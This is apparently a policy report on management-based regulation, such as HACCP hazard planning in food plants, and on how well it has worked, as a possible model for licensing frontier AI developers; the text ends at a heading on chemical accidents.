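# Management-based regulation as a model for licensing frontier AI developers

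## What is management-based regulation, and when should it work?

Management-based regulation requires firms in hazardous industries to analyse the hazards of their own operations, write plans to control them, and keep records that outsiders can check, but lets each firm choose its methods. US agencies adopted such rules during the 1990s for seafood, meat and poultry processors and for plants that handle dangerous chemicals. Versions also exist in Australian workplace safety law and on British railways. More recently, scholars and legislators have taken up the approach for artificial intelligence. A government could enforce such rules through licences, allowing a company to train or release its most powerful AI models only after it satisfies a regulator that it manages their risks properly. Judging whether the record in food, chemicals and other industries supports licensing first requires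 understanding what these rules demand and why they should be expected to change what firms do.

The term comes from Coglianese and Lazer's *Management-Based Regulation* (2003). Earlier writers had described much the same approach under labels such as "enforced self-regulation" and "process-based" standards, but mostly one industry at a time. Economists and lawyers who compared regulatory tools in general usually considered only two, prescribing equipment and prescribing results. Coglianese and Lazer argued for management-based regulation as a third and tried to work out when a government should prefer it.

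### Planning, acting and producing results

In their scheme, any organisation plans, acts and produces outputs. The outputs include the goods it sells and the side effects that other people bear, such as pollution or illness. A regulator ultimately wants to change the side effects, but it can step in at any of the three stages, with a different kind of rule for each. In a plant that grinds beef, for example, one hazard is *Salmonella*, a bacterium that an inspector cannot see or smell.

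Technology-based regulation applies at the acting stage by prescribing the equipment or steps that a firm must use. A regulator might order the beef plant to chill all meat to a stated temperature before grinding and to scald the grinder every four hours. An inspector with a thermometer and a clock can check compliance. But the order does little for a plant whose contamination comes from somewhere else, such as a leaking drain, and it gives nobody a reason to look for a cheaper or better method.

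Performance-based regulation applies at the output stage. The regulator sets a measurable result and lets the firm choose how to achieve it. The beef plant, for example, might have to keep the share of its samples that test positive for *Salmonella* below a fixed limit, but it could scald, chill, change suppliers or use any other method to do so. The US Department of Agriculture (USDA) adopted standards of this type for *Salmonella* and *E. coli* in 1996 to supplement its main rule.

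That main rule was management-based, and it works at the planning stage. It requires meat and poultry plants to follow a planning system called Hazard Analysis and Critical Control Points (HACCP). The beef plant draws a flow chart of production from the moment the meat arrives and identifies what could go wrong at each step. It then chooses its critical control points, the steps where it can remove a hazard or reduce it to an acceptable level. Cold storage before grinding would be an obvious candidate. The plant sets its own limit for each point, such as a maximum temperature, and decides how often a worker will check it. The plan must also require staff to respond when a reading is outside the limit by finding and removing the cause, taking steps to prevent a recurrence, and keeping any adulterated meat off the market. USDA inspectors can read the plan and the records and take their own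 samples. They do not approve the plan in advance, but they can later find the plant in violation if the plan is inadequate or if contaminated meat leaves the plant.

HACCP is typical in what it asks for. Putting together the descriptions in Coglianese and Lazer and in later work, a required plan usually contains:

- an analysis of the hazards at each stage of the operation, often with a ranking by seriousness;
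- the measures the firm has chosen against them, and sometimes the alternatives it considered;
- written operating procedures, including procedures for emergencies;
- training for the employees who carry them out;
- monitoring, with a procedure for correcting what goes wrong;
- periodic audits and revision of the plan itself;
- records of all this, open to the regulator.

In *Leashes, not guardrails*, Coglianese and Crum (2025) adapt the list to AI. A developer would document what its system is for and how it is used, identify possible failures and harms, and perhaps carry out adversarial testing ("red-teaming") while training the model.

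Management-based rules differ in how much they specify about a firm's plan. A 1989 Massachusetts law on toxic chemicals requires "a comprehensive economic and technical evaluation" of ways to use less of them, and its regulations add little more than a demand for good faith and reasonable effort. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) was more specific in its Risk Management Program, created in 1996 to protect the public from chemical releases. The program lists eight matters that the operating procedures for a chemical process must cover, from first start-up to equipment inspection, and requires refresher training at least every three years. If the criteria are vague, inspectors can hardly enforce them without being arbitrary, and a firm that has won over its inspector can exploit the ambiguity. If they are very detailed, firms lose the freedom that made the approach attractive, and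 the rule becomes more like technology-based regulation.

### The National Academies' four types

People who write about regulation use these labels loosely, which matters when applying evidence from one industry to another. The Regulatory Review's *Designing Safety Regulations for High-Hazard Industries* (2017) reported that writers sometimes mislabel management rules as "performance-based". A committee of the US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine tried to clear this up in a 2018 report on dangerous industries. Its scheme, in the National Academies' *Conceptual Framework for Regulatory Design*, classifies rules by whether they command a means or an end, and whether they target one link in the chain of causes (micro) or the whole problem that worries the regulator (macro). Applied to the beef plant, these distinctions give four types of rule.

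| | The rule commands a means | The rule commands an end |
|---|---|---|
| **One link in the chain** | Micro-means: scald the grinder every four hours | Micro-ends: keep positive *Salmonella* tests below a limit |
| **The whole problem** | Macro-means: analyse the plant's hazards and run a HACCP plan | Macro-ends: do not make customers ill, or pay if you do |

Three of the boxes match the earlier scheme. Micro-means rules are technology-based, micro-ends rules are performance-based, and macro-means rules are management-based. The remaining box, macro-ends, holds general duties and liability for harm, which Coglianese and Lazer had mentioned only in passing. The committee doubted that liability alone is enough to prevent catastrophes, because firms may believe an accident will never happen and bankruptcy limits what they can be made to pay.

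The committee's table of common labels uses "performance-based regulation" for both output limits and management rules, so a study that reports good results from "performance-based" safety rules could be about either. The committee also classed the safety case as a management rule. A safety case is an operator's documented argument, with evidence, that a particular installation is safe enough to run, and it is common in industries where operators need permission to start. The committee adapted its four-way table from a 2010 paper by Coglianese, so the table should not count as independent support for the 2003 scheme.

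The committee also noted that management rules prescribe a great deal, although they are commonly thought of as the opposite of "prescriptive" rules. A firm must control its hazards through analysis, planning and review, even if it would prefer another method, but it can choose details such as the valve, the temperature or the test. The National Academies add that, in practice, regulators who require management systems tend to combine them with specific rules aimed at known sources of risk, much as the USDA set *Salmonella* limits alongside HACCP.

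### What a licence adds

A licence is permission to do something that would be illegal without it. An authority can refuse it, attach conditions to it, suspend it or withdraw it. The US Administrative Procedure Act, in the National Archives' text, uses a broader definition that includes permits, certificates, approvals, registrations and any "other form of permission". Its definition of licensing includes granting, renewing, suspending and revoking a licence. A firm that has only registered may therefore hold a licence under the Act, even though no official judged whether it should operate.

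Licensing is a separate choice from the design of the rules. The National Academies treat permits and licences as one strategy for securing compliance, alongside inspections and penalties after the fact, and a government can attach any of them to any type of rule. The beef plant's licence could depend on owning the right chilling equipment, passing *Salmonella* tests, having an adequate hazard plan, or some mixture of these. Management rules can also apply without a licence. The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration's 1992 process safety management standard requires plants to analyse and control their chemical hazards, but they do not need the agency's permission to operate.

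Frontier developers are companies, such as OpenAI and Google, that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, though each law sets its own thresholds for which companies count. Requiring these developers to hold a licence does not settle what they would have to show to get one. A regulator could ask for specified security equipment, test results below some danger level, or evidence that the company identifies and controls its own risks. Only the last requirement would make the licence management-based.

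### Two conditions

Coglianese and Lazer start from transaction costs, the costs of finding, writing, monitoring and enforcing an effective rule. If these were zero, any of the three kinds of regulation would work. An all-knowing agency could write a perfect equipment standard for every plant, or charge each plant exactly for the harm it caused. Real agencies have limited staff and know less than firms do about how a given production line behaves. Firms have that knowledge but lack the motive to spend money on public goals or to share what they know. The choice between instruments therefore depends on which one lets a government use firms' knowledge at the lowest cost.

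Coglianese and Lazer's answer depends on how hard it is to measure the harm, or something that tracks it closely, and on how much firms differ from one another and change over time. Carbon dioxide emissions count as easy to measure, even without a detector on the chimney, because an official can calculate them from the fuel burned. A performance rule is workable when measurement is easy. When firms run similar operations with settled technology, an agency can find a good method and require all of them to use it. When harm is hard to measure and firms differ or keep changing, both of those rules work badly, and Coglianese and Lazer see a strong theoretical case for regulating management.

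Food processing fits the description. A laboratory can detect *Salmonella*, but perishable meat sometimes has to ship before the results come back, and contamination can vary so much within one lot that a few samples may miss it. Attribution is difficult too. In 2001 a US appeals court held that the USDA had exceeded its statutory authority with its *Salmonella* standard, because the tests partly measured contamination already on the meat when it reached the plant. Processors also differ from one another, even within a narrow trade. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) observed that no two juice makers shared the same ingredients, techniques and premises. The measurement problem is even clearer with chemical accidents, which are so rare that an inspector learns little from a year without one.

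AI, according to Coglianese and Crum, meets both conditions.

The two conditions identify cases where other kinds of rule do badly, but this does not show that management rules do well in those cases. Near the end of their article, Coglianese and Lazer concede that the same circumstances may also make it hard for a government to say what good management is. An agency that cannot specify the right equipment for a plant, or measure how much harm the plant does, must still judge the plant's own analysis. Coglianese and Lazer also say that the approach need not be limited to these conditions, since better management might achieve more than the available technology even in a uniform industry.

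### The firm's decision in two stages

Suppose the conditions hold and a government adopts a management rule. A planning mandate is a legal duty to make a plan, and an implementation mandate is a legal duty to carry it out. The government can impose either or both, and Coglianese and Lazer use a small decision model to show which a firm needs. The firm first decides whether to plan. If it plans, it learns what carrying out the plan would be worth to it, and then decides whether to go ahead. The model has four quantities:

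- P1, the expected penalty for not planning, which is the size of the penalty multiplied by the chance of incurring it;
- P2, the expected penalty for making a plan and then shelving it;
- Cp, the cost of planning;
- M, the firm's own gain or loss from carrying out the plan, which it discovers only by planning.

The firm therefore faces three possible outcomes. If it never plans, it loses P1. If it plans but doesn't implement it, it loses Cp + P2. If it plans and implements the plan, it ends with M − Cp.

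The model is easiest to solve by starting from the second decision. By then the firm has already spent Cp, so the cost of planning doesn't affect its choice. It compares M with a loss of P2 and implements the plan when M > −P2. If there is no penalty for shelving a plan, the firm carries out only plans that make it money. If the expected penalty is $300,000, it also carries out plans with a net cost of less than $300,000.

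At the first decision the firm does not yet know M, so it uses the expected value, E(M). This is the average payoff across everything the analysis might find, assuming the firm responds as well as it can. It plans when E(M) − Cp > −P1, or equivalently when Cp < E(M) + P1. A penalty for not planning makes planning more attractive. A penalty for shelving plans makes planning less attractive at this stage, because it lowers E(M) by making bad news from the analysis cost the firm money.

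If both penalties were zero, the firm's choices would depend on whether it expected planning to be worthwhile and whether, once it had a plan, implementing it was worthwhile. These two conditions give the four scenarios.

| | Implementing pays the firm (M > 0) | Implementing costs the firm (M < 0) |
|---|---|---|
| **Planning looks worthwhile (E(M) > Cp)** | A: no mandate needed | C: implementation mandate |
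| **Planning does not look worthwhile (E(M) < Cp)** | B: planning mandate | D: both mandates |

In scenario A, the firm regulates itself. The European Union's Eco-Management and Audit Scheme relies on firms doing this. It offers them voluntary guidelines for environmental management, on the theory that pollution is often a sign of waste. Many firms have followed the guidelines, though Coglianese and Lazer acknowledge that some may have done so for the publicity.

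In scenario B, the firm would act on a plan if it had one, but the search looks too expensive to begin, so a planning mandate is enough. The Massachusetts law on toxic chemicals fits this logic, although it began as a political compromise. Coglianese and Nash (2006), in *Management-Based Strategies*, trace it to a cluster of childhood leukaemia cases in the town of Woburn, after which campaigners looked strong enough to win outright bans on many chemicals. Industry negotiated, and the resulting law requires firms to study their use of toxic chemicals and write reduction plans, which a state-authorised planner must certify, but it doesn't require them to carry out the plans. In a 1997 survey that Coglianese and Lazer cite, about 80% of facilities reported carrying out at least some of the projects they had identified. This is consistent with the scenario but is weak evidence for it, because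 the facilities were reporting on themselves, "at least some" could mean only a few projects, and the survey figure doesn't show how many projects would have gone ahead without the law.

In Scenario C, the firm plans voluntarily, hoping to save money, and finds a measure that would benefit the public at a net cost to itself. The table lists only an implementation mandate for this case. But the firm can foresee that mandate, so it may avoid looking for such measures.

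Coglianese and Lazer illustrate the danger with an example. A firm thinks planning has a 10% chance of revealing a change worth $1 million to it and a 90% chance of revealing nothing worth doing. The expected value is $100,000, so the firm plans as long as planning costs less than that. If a regulator can compel the firm to fix hazards, the firm also faces a 10% chance of finding one that it must spend $2 million to fix, with no benefit to itself. The expected value becomes $100,000 minus $200,000, or -$100,000, and the firm would refuse to plan even if planning were free. The public then loses both the $2 million repair and any good the profitable change would have done, which the firm would have looked for without the regulator.

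Suppose planning costs $40,000, failing to plan carries no penalty, and the regulator penalises a firm only for shelving something its plan identified. If the expected penalty for shelving is below $600,000, the firm plans, takes the $1 million if it turns up, and shelves the $2 million repair if that turns up. If the penalty is between $600,000 and $2 million, the firm doesn't plan. Above $2 million, it would make the repair if it knew about it, so it still doesn't plan. A penalty for shelving alone, however large, therefore doesn't get the hazard fixed. The regulator must also penalise the failure to plan, by more than $140,000 in expectation (the $100,000 loss plus the $40,000 cost of planning). If it catches only one in ten of the firms that fail to plan, the fine must be over $1.4 million.

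That combination is scenario D, where the firm lacks the incentive both to plan and to implement. Coglianese and Lazer think this is probably the most common case, and they include food safety in it. Investigators can seldom trace an illness to a particular plant, so a plant captures little of the benefit of its own caution. HACCP therefore mandates both planning and implementation. The same inequalities would hold for a frontier developer, but with much larger sums.

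### What the regulator has to be able to see

The model assumes that a firm either plans or does not, and that the regulator can see what the firm finds. Real firms have other options. If a firm faces a stiff penalty for having no plan, but inspectors check only that a plan exists, it can buy the cheapest document that will pass. This is paper compliance, which means having the required documents without the practices they describe. A firm can also do the analysis honestly but write down only part of it. In the example above, a firm that investigates, keeps quiet about the $2 million hazard and takes the gain from any $1 million improvement it finds expects to come out $60,000 ahead and pays no penalty. Coglianese and Lazer note the irony that firms can most easily hide the hazards an outsider would miss, even though their ability to spot those hazards is the reason for regulating management.

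They conclude that a regulator in scenario D needs to be able to examine the data behind a plan, judge whether the plan follows from the data, and verify that the firm carries out the plan. The supports they mention include penalties for falsified records, protection for whistleblowers and some independent measurement. Inspecting plans takes different expertise from checking equipment against a list, and the National Academies count the shortage of inspectors who have it among the main disadvantages of management rules. Smaller firms can have a similar problem, as they may need to hire people to do the analysis.

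The regulator must also choose when to review a firm's plan. It can require approval before the firm acts on the plan, have firms file plans without reviewing them, or ask to see the plan at a routine inspection or after an accident. Coglianese and Lazer favour early involvement where nobody can state in advance what an acceptable plan looks like, where firms have reason to treat planning as a formality, and where officials have expertise that firms could use. These conditions favour requiring approval in the harder cases. But the regulator must still inspect firms after approving their plans, and an agency with many sites and few staff may be unable to do both. When they wrote, Canada required fish processors to have their HACCP plans approved beforehand and the United States did not. Coglianese and Lazer attribute the difference to the Canadian agency being able to afford the reviews when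 the FDA could not.

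## Did hazard planning in food plants make food safer?

The food industry developed HACCP for the US space program. The makers of astronauts' meals would have had to test an extremely large number of finished products to be confident in them, so they controlled the production steps instead. In December 1997 the law began to require similar planning from fish processors, under what the FDA (2000) called the first national regulatory program based on HACCP principles. Meat and poultry plants followed in stages between January 1998 and January 2000, and juice makers between 2002 and 2004. The planning requirement was almost the same in all three industries, but other legal requirements and the frequency of inspections differed, so it is hard to say how much of any improvement came from planning.

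### One batch of apple juice

Juice is the easiest of the three to follow. A large outbreak of illness from apple juice in October 1996 led the FDA to start work on a rule, which it published in January 2001. Shellee Anderson, a food technologist at the agency, described the rule's requirements in Food Safety Magazine. The example below uses illustrative times and temperatures for a small plant that presses apples, heats the juice and bottles it.

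1. Hazard analysis: the plant lists what could make the juice dangerous, such as bacteria on the fruit, cleaning chemicals or broken glass. It judges how likely and how serious each one is, and decides that *E. coli* is reasonably likely to occur.
2. Critical control points: washing the apples removes some bacteria, but only the heater can be relied on to kill them. The plant makes the heater its critical control point.
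3. Critical limits: the plant has evidence that 72°C for 15 seconds kills enough bacteria, and it adopts those values as its minimum.
4. Monitoring: a worker reads the temperature and the holding time every half hour.
5. Corrective action: the plan states what the worker must do when a reading falls below the limit.
6. Verification: a supervisor reviews the readings, checks the thermometer against an accurate one, and confirms that staff follow the plan.
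7. Record-keeping: the plant keeps the hazard analysis, the plan, the readings and the supervisor's checks for the FDA to inspect.

One morning's monitoring record might look like this.

| Time | Temperature | Holding time | Worker's entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9:00 | 73.1°C | 15 seconds | Within limit |
| 9:30 | 72.6°C | 15 seconds | Within limit |
| 10:00 | 70.4°C | 15 seconds | Below limit. Stopped line, held all juice bottled since 9:30 |
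| 10:40 | 73.0°C | 15 seconds | Replaced steam valve, restarted line |

The heater could have failed at any time after the last good reading at 9:30, so the plant has to hold everything it bottled since then. It can then reheat or destroy that juice. Replacing the valve fixes the cause of the failure. A plant that took readings every four hours would have had much more juice to hold, and a greater chance that some had already shipped.

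The juice rule also requires validation, which means showing that the plan would control the hazard if everyone followed it. A plant can follow its plan perfectly and still sell dangerous juice. If the 72°C limit were too low for the bacteria in question, the juice could make customers ill even though every recorded temperature was within the limit.

So far this is ordinary management-based regulation, but the FDA also included a performance standard in the planning rule instead of letting each plant decide how safe its juice must be. The rule requires a "5-log" reduction in the most resistant dangerous microbe likely to be in the juice. Each log is a tenfold cut, so five logs reduce the microbe 100,000-fold, for example from a million bacteria to ten.

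Under the juice rule, citrus processors may treat the surface of undamaged fruit instead of the juice, because scientists thought the inside of an intact orange might be clean. Since that was uncertain, these processors must test for *E. coli*, taking a sample for every 1,000 gallons and at least one every five working days. If two samples in any run of seven are positive, the plant must switch at once to another method, such as pasteurisation, and review its records. If the records show that staff departed from the plan, the plant corrects that, but if staff followed it, the plan itself has failed and the plant must validate its controls again.

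### What happened to illness and contamination

The best-designed study of whether hazard planning made food safer is *The economic impact of the Food and Drug Administration's Final Juice HACCP* (Minor and Parrett, 2017). Using data on illnesses and outbreaks that the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) collected from 1998 to 2008, it estimates that the juice rule prevented between 462 and 508 illnesses a year from products containing juice.

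The method, difference-in-differences, compares the change in a group covered by a rule with the change over the same years in a group that isn't. If juice illnesses had fallen by 600 a year while illnesses in the comparison group fell by 100, the estimated effect of the rule would be 500 fewer illnesses a year. The comparison removes the effect of changes common to both groups, such as better refrigeration or a change in how doctors report food poisoning. It relies on the assumption that, without the rule, illnesses in both groups would have changed by the same amount. That is hard to be sure of for outbreaks, which are infrequent and vary a lot in size, so a single bad year can shift the result.

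Minor and Parrett conclude that the rule's benefit compares favourably with its estimated cost. The FDA estimated the recurring cost at $23 million a year, a figure quoted in the Mercatus Center's *Federal Regulation of Food Safety*, which works out to roughly $45,000 to $50,000 for each illness prevented. That is a lot to spend to prevent an upset stomach but little to prevent a death, so whether the rule was worth its cost depends heavily on how severe the prevented cases were and how many cases go unreported.

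In the Mercatus document, which is testimony to the US Senate from a market-oriented research centre, the witness opposed the whole approach. He argued that HACCP mandates had failed in seafood, juice and meat, and said of juice, "The solution was not HACCP, it was pasteurization." This goes too far, because a pasteuriser that nobody monitors can fail unnoticed, as one did for half an hour in the example above. But he has a point about what the study can show. Every juice maker under the rule had to plan for hazards, and nearly all also had to meet the 100,000-fold standard. (Makers of shelf-stable juice and concentrate, whose heating already kills far more, could claim an exemption from the pathogen controls.) Nobody observed juice makers that had the plan without the standard, so the 462 to 508 illnesses are evidence for the two combined.

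Raw oysters are a harder case for hazard planning because they are not heated, and processors have no other dependable way to remove the contamination. In the same testimony, the witness said that illnesses from raw oysters had almost doubled by 2011 despite the seafood rule. A single product may be a poor basis for judging a rule that covers hundreds of species, but the FDA itself said that HACCP is premised on using controls that science has already shown to work. When the agency knows of no such control, it has not always relied on processors' planning. Its *Seafood Product Inspection and Sampling Program* (2026), which takes effect in November 2026, treats ungutted fish longer than five inches as adulterated if a processor has smoked, salted or dried them, because the agency knows of no safe way to process them.

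The results for meat and poultry look better, but the evidence is weaker in design. The USDA sampled for *Salmonella* before and after HACCP and found that it had fallen by about 10% to 60%, depending on the product. Illness from seven bacteria that the CDC tracks fell by 23% between 1996 and 2001. Coglianese and Lazer report both figures in *Management-Based Regulation* but treat the illness figure as only suggestive.

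Both are before-and-after comparisons, so they can't separate the effect of the rule from anything else that changed over the same years. The rule that brought in HACCP also set limits for *Salmonella*, so even a real drop in contamination could have come from the limits. The illness count covers all foods, including eggs and vegetables, which meat plants don't handle. It also starts in 1996, two years before even the largest meat plants had to adopt HACCP, so part of the fall may have happened before the rule had any effect. The staggered deadlines offered a better test. Large plants had to comply by January 1998, small ones a year later and very small ones a year after that, so researchers could have compared *Salmonella* in meat from large plants during 1998 with *Salmonella* in meat from plants that did not yet have to comply.

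Whether the HACCP rule paid for itself depends on how much of the 23% fall it caused. According to the Mercatus testimony, the USDA calculated that the rule would do so if it cut foodborne illness by 14% to 17%. It easily met that threshold if it caused the whole fall, but not if it caused only half. Most people close to the subject thought the reforms had helped. The Congressional Research Service (2002) reported that most consumer advocates, scientists and USDA officials, as well as the industry, said that meat had become safer. These people were well informed, but many of them were looking at the same two trends.

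There is hardly any evidence on outcomes for seafood. The FDA did not collect baseline contamination figures before its rule began, so it could only measure whether processors changed their habits, which they did. In a 1992 survey of riskier seafood businesses, an average of 12% monitored their controls and kept records in the way the rule later required. In 1998, the average for the same kinds of business was 63%. The share that kept all surfaces touching food in proper condition rose from 49% in 1992 to 75% in 1998 and 87% in 1999. The FDA said this was the first measurable improvement in sanitation it had seen in years.

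These large changes are evidence in the rule's favour. However, the FDA was evaluating its own program, and it had also started to inspect processors about once a year instead of once every four years. The more frequent inspections might have led processors to keep surfaces cleaner even without hazard plans.

### What the plans left out

Congress's audit office, now called the Government Accountability Office (GAO), assessed the quality of the plans. Its report, *Federal Oversight of Seafood Does Not Sufficiently Protect Consumers* (2001), used the FDA's inspection data for 1999, the second year of the rule. Of 2,470 products that needed a HACCP plan, 542 had none, and inspectors found serious deficiencies in the plans for another 1,080. The remaining 848, about a third, had a plan that met the standard.

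The FDA replied that its grading was strict. A plan passed only if all five main parts were right: the hazards, control points, limits, monitoring and record-keeping. The objection has some merit, because a typical failing plan was probably mostly sound. In 1999, processors with a plan got each part right about 79% of the time on average. If errors were spread at random, only about 31% of these processors would have gotten all five right (0.79⁵). The actual share was 44%, up from 31% in 1998.

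But the missing part could be essential to safety. Among plans for cooked seafood that people eat without reheating, 40% lacked adequate limits for cooking time and temperature. Such a plan might describe the hazards well without giving the cook enough information to control them.

Some gaps in hazard plans came from the regulator. The FDA's guide to seafood hazards did not list methylmercury, a poison that builds up in large fish and can damage the brains of young children, and the agency advised processors and inspectors not to list it either. In 1998 and 1999 the agency found mercury at or above the action level in 9 of the 18 samples of imported shark and swordfish it tested. The FDA reasoned that most commercial species contain very little mercury and that people seldom eat the expensive ones that contain more. That may be true, but firms that planned exactly as the agency advised would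 all have missed the same hazard. Letting firms choose their own controls gives little protection against a hazard that both the industry and its regulator leave out.

Meat plants did no better. The USDA's Food Safety and Inspection Service (FSIS), which enforces the meat rules, sent teams to examine 47 plants in depth during 2000 and 2001. GAO's *Meat and Poultry* (2002) reports that the teams found significant violations at 44 plants, 42 of which had incomplete hazard analyses. At 35, the plan failed to identify adequate control points. One plant recognised that live animals could bring in bacteria but named USDA inspection as its control.

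The figure of 44 out of 47 cannot represent the whole industry, although it has sometimes been used that way. FSIS picked these plants because they looked dangerous. Thirty-one had failed two consecutive sets of *Salmonella* tests, and twelve had tested positive for *Listeria* or a dangerous strain of *E. coli*. A more informative finding is that 15 of the 47 had not listed the pathogen that prompted their review as a hazard likely to occur.

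A second set of reviews is a better guide to ordinary plants, because FSIS chose the plants at random within each district. At 51 of 56 plants (91%) in three districts, reviewers found failures to meet basic requirements that the resident inspectors had not written up. The most common problem was a lack of documents to support the hazard analysis. Without these documents, nobody outside a plant could tell whether it understood its hazards well enough. Some of the plants may have, and a missing document does not itself make meat unsafe.

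### What inspectors could see

FSIS had plenty of inspectors, with about 7,500 for some 5,000 plants, and about 4,100 of them oversaw HACCP. Yet in the 2001 fiscal year they recorded no HACCP violations in 55% of plants. Agency officials told GAO that this surprised them, and one suggested that inspectors who found nothing for a whole year might not understand the job. Some of those plants may have had no violations. But at 10 of 43 plants where in-depth reviews found serious problems in carrying out the plan, inspectors had recorded no HACCP violations in the previous twelve months.

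Part of the problem was that inspectors lacked the training to judge whether a plan was scientifically sound, so FSIS did not expect them to. It had begun to appoint specialists who could, and in one district they reviewed 59 plants, most of which had shown signs of trouble. They suspended 3, threatened 17 with enforcement and told 24 to reassess their plans. By May 2002 FSIS had 32 such specialists nationwide, and an official estimated that it might need 500.

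The FDA had no complete list of seafood processors because it did not require them to register, so it searched for them in newspapers, trade magazines and the telephone book. GAO estimated that in 48% of inspections in the three districts that produced the most seafood, the plant was not making the product the inspector had chosen to examine that day. The inspector then checked the paperwork and usually did not return. In 2004, GAO found some improvement in the FDA's oversight of imported seafood, including more inspections of foreign firms. The FDA's 2026 program still requires inspectors to report whether the firm was processing the chosen product during the inspection, so an office can at least tell which inspections covered only records.

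Poor visibility weakens a firm's reason to comply, and Alberini, Lichtenberg and colleagues (2005), in *Was It Something I Ate?*, built a model to show how. A firm puts in some level of effort, *a*, while its HACCP plan calls for a level *ā*. The inspector does not see *a* but an estimate of it, *y*, where

*y = a + (1 − m)ε*

Here *ε* is a random error that averages zero, and *m* is the precision of the inspection. The closer *m* is to 1, the smaller the error. The firm pays a penalty if it appears to fall short of its plan, and it chooses the effort that minimises its costs plus the expected penalty.

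Firms have more reason to follow their plans when inspections are precise. Suppose a plan calls for 10 units of effort, a firm is fined $100,000 if inspectors estimate that it put in less, and the inspectors' errors follow a bell curve. If the estimates are typically off by 8 units, a firm that puts in 8 units has about a 60% chance of a fine and a firm that puts in 12 has about a 40% chance, so the extra effort saves about $20,000 in expected fines. If the estimates are typically off by only 1 unit, the chances are about 98% and 2%, and the same effort saves about $95,000. A firm for which the extra effort costs $50,000 would make it in the second case but not in the first.

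Alberini and colleagues examined inspection records for 4,443 US seafood plants from the start of the program to June 2002. The published version of the study, Alberini, Lichtenberg and colleagues (2008), found that the threat of an inspection made plants more likely to comply with the old sanitation rules, but not with HACCP. Complying with HACCP did not improve compliance on sanitation either, although the FDA had expected the two to support each other. A University of Maryland research brief, *Seafood Safety Regulations*, states that likelier inspection lowered HACCP compliance. The published abstract does not make that claim, and the earlier working paper had found a deterrent effect on HACCP that was too weak to be statistically significant. It is safer to conclude that the threat of inspection had no detectable effect on HACCP compliance.

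Their model suggests that one explanation is that a dirty floor is easier to see than a bad hazard analysis. The FDA's enforcement policy suggests another. Unless there was an imminent danger to health, the agency planned to send advice after a plant's first inspection, send a written warning after the second, and go to court only after the third. A firm with a poor plan therefore had little to fear from an inspection in the first two years. Warnings were also slow. The FDA's manual allowed 15 working days to approve one, but in 2000 the average was 73 days. With the expected penalty for not planning close to zero, the decision model in the previous section predicts the result that Alberini and colleagues found.

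The FDA also did not concentrate on the plants that most needed attention. The published study found some targeting by product risk but none by past compliance. According to the Maryland brief, the FDA waited about 51 days longer than usual to return to a plant that had failed to develop a required plan. Plants with annual sales above $1 million got their next visit about a third sooner than the smallest ones. This may be justified because large plants feed more people, but they may also have the most reason to comply anyway.

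These data end in 2002, when many small processors were still learning what a hazard analysis was, so they are a poor guide to how the program works today. They are better evidence of what to expect in the early years of any planning rule, if the regulator is lenient at first and its inspectors are also learning.

### Testing the meat as well as the plan

Product tests partly get around this difficulty, because an inspector who cannot evaluate a plan can still swab a carcass. FSIS collected a set of *Salmonella* samples, one on each production day, and compared the share that were positive with a limit for that product. For steers, the limit was 1% of carcasses. The in-depth reviews showed that these tests found plants whose written plans had missed the problem.

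The appeals court decision described earlier, *Supreme Beef v. USDA* (2001), limited what the department could do when a plant failed a test. The court reasoned that a grinder can fail because of the meat it buys, so a failed test does not by itself prove that the plant did anything wrong. This objection is fair, but it greatly weakens testing, which is the simplest check on a plan. To act on a failed test, the department would have to show what the plant did wrong, using the plan and records that its inspectors found so hard to judge.

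Under FSIS guidance from July 2002, failed tests trigger an investigation of a plant's management but do not determine its outcome. After one failed set of tests, the agency notifies the plant and assesses its HACCP procedures. After a second, the plant must reassess its HACCP plan and FSIS sends in a review team. This process can be slow. Plants that failed two sets in a row and passed the third completed that third set an average of 20 months after the first failure.

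### Boar's Head

The most serious recent failure happened at a plant that had both HACCP and frequent testing. Between May and November 2024, *Listeria* infections spread among people who had eaten liverwurst from a Boar's Head factory in Jarratt, Virginia, according to FSIS's *Review of the Boar's Head Listeria monocytogenes Outbreak* (2025). *Listeria* is a bacterium that can cause a severe and often fatal infection. WLJ's *FSIS issues Boar's Head listeria report* (2025) reports that the outbreak made 61 people ill in 19 states. Sixty went to hospital and ten died. The company recalled more than 7 million pounds of meat.

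FSIS had sampled the Boar's Head plant every month, the highest frequency it uses, but the samples did not reveal the problem (Beach, 2025, *Food Safety and Inspection Service reports on Boar's Head investigation*). Sampling can miss bacteria that are on only one slicer or under one drip that day. Inspectors walking through the building, however, had recorded dead insects, dripping ceilings and black mould near the machines, and Schneider (2025) reported that such violations were routine at the plant. When FSIS reviewed the records from January 2022 onwards, it named inadequate sanitation as a notable contributing factor.

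Sanitation fits awkwardly into HACCP because the method directs attention to a few critical steps. For cooked meat the obvious critical step is cooking, but condensation can drip onto the meat afterwards even when the cooking is done perfectly. A detailed hazard plan for the oven would therefore not have protected the people who ate the liverwurst. The FDA's seafood rule partly addresses this problem by requiring processors to monitor sanitation as well as their control points. Because sanitation involves the whole building, processors may monitor it either within their HACCP systems or separately. Years before the outbreak, the Mercatus testimony had already attributed most food safety failures in processing plants to cleaning, sanitation or management.

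It is also hard to blame a lack of information. In 2002 GAO found that FSIS had no clear criteria for deciding when violations were repeats, even though repeated small violations can be evidence that a plant's system has broken down. Inspectors had marked 559 of the 1,180 violation records GAO examined from 16 troubled plants as repeats, but they disagreed about what counted. More than twenty years later, after the Boar's Head disaster, FSIS proposed, among other remedies, training and tools to help inspectors recognise and respond to "systemic food safety issues". This weakness is close to the one GAO found, though a single disaster cannot show how common it is across the industry.

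The inspectors at Jarratt worked for the state of Virginia under an agreement with the federal inspection agency, FSIS, according to the official review quoted in *FSIS confirms that the Boar's Head Plant it inspected for years was, a mess* (Marler). FSIS ordered a full food safety assessment of the plant only when investigators were already tracing the outbreak. Its reasons included the outbreak and data on the plant going back to January (FSIS, 2024). FSIS then assessed every Boar's Head plant in the country in person. *USDA inspectors found insects, slime and 'general filth' at Boar's Head plants* (Aleccia, 2025) reported that inspectors had documented unsanitary conditions at several of the others.

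A meat plant cannot legally operate without federal inspection, so FSIS could have stopped production at Jarratt by suspending inspection there. But it had long been reluctant to keep suspensions in force. In the three districts that GAO examined in 2002, FSIS put suspensions on hold at nearly all suspended plants, often on the same day. The plants then kept operating for an average of ten months while they were supposed to be fixing the problem, although the agency's guidance allowed at most 90 days. FSIS suspended inspection at Jarratt in 2024, after people had fallen ill, and the company closed the plant for good that September.

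## Did management rules prevent chemical accidents?

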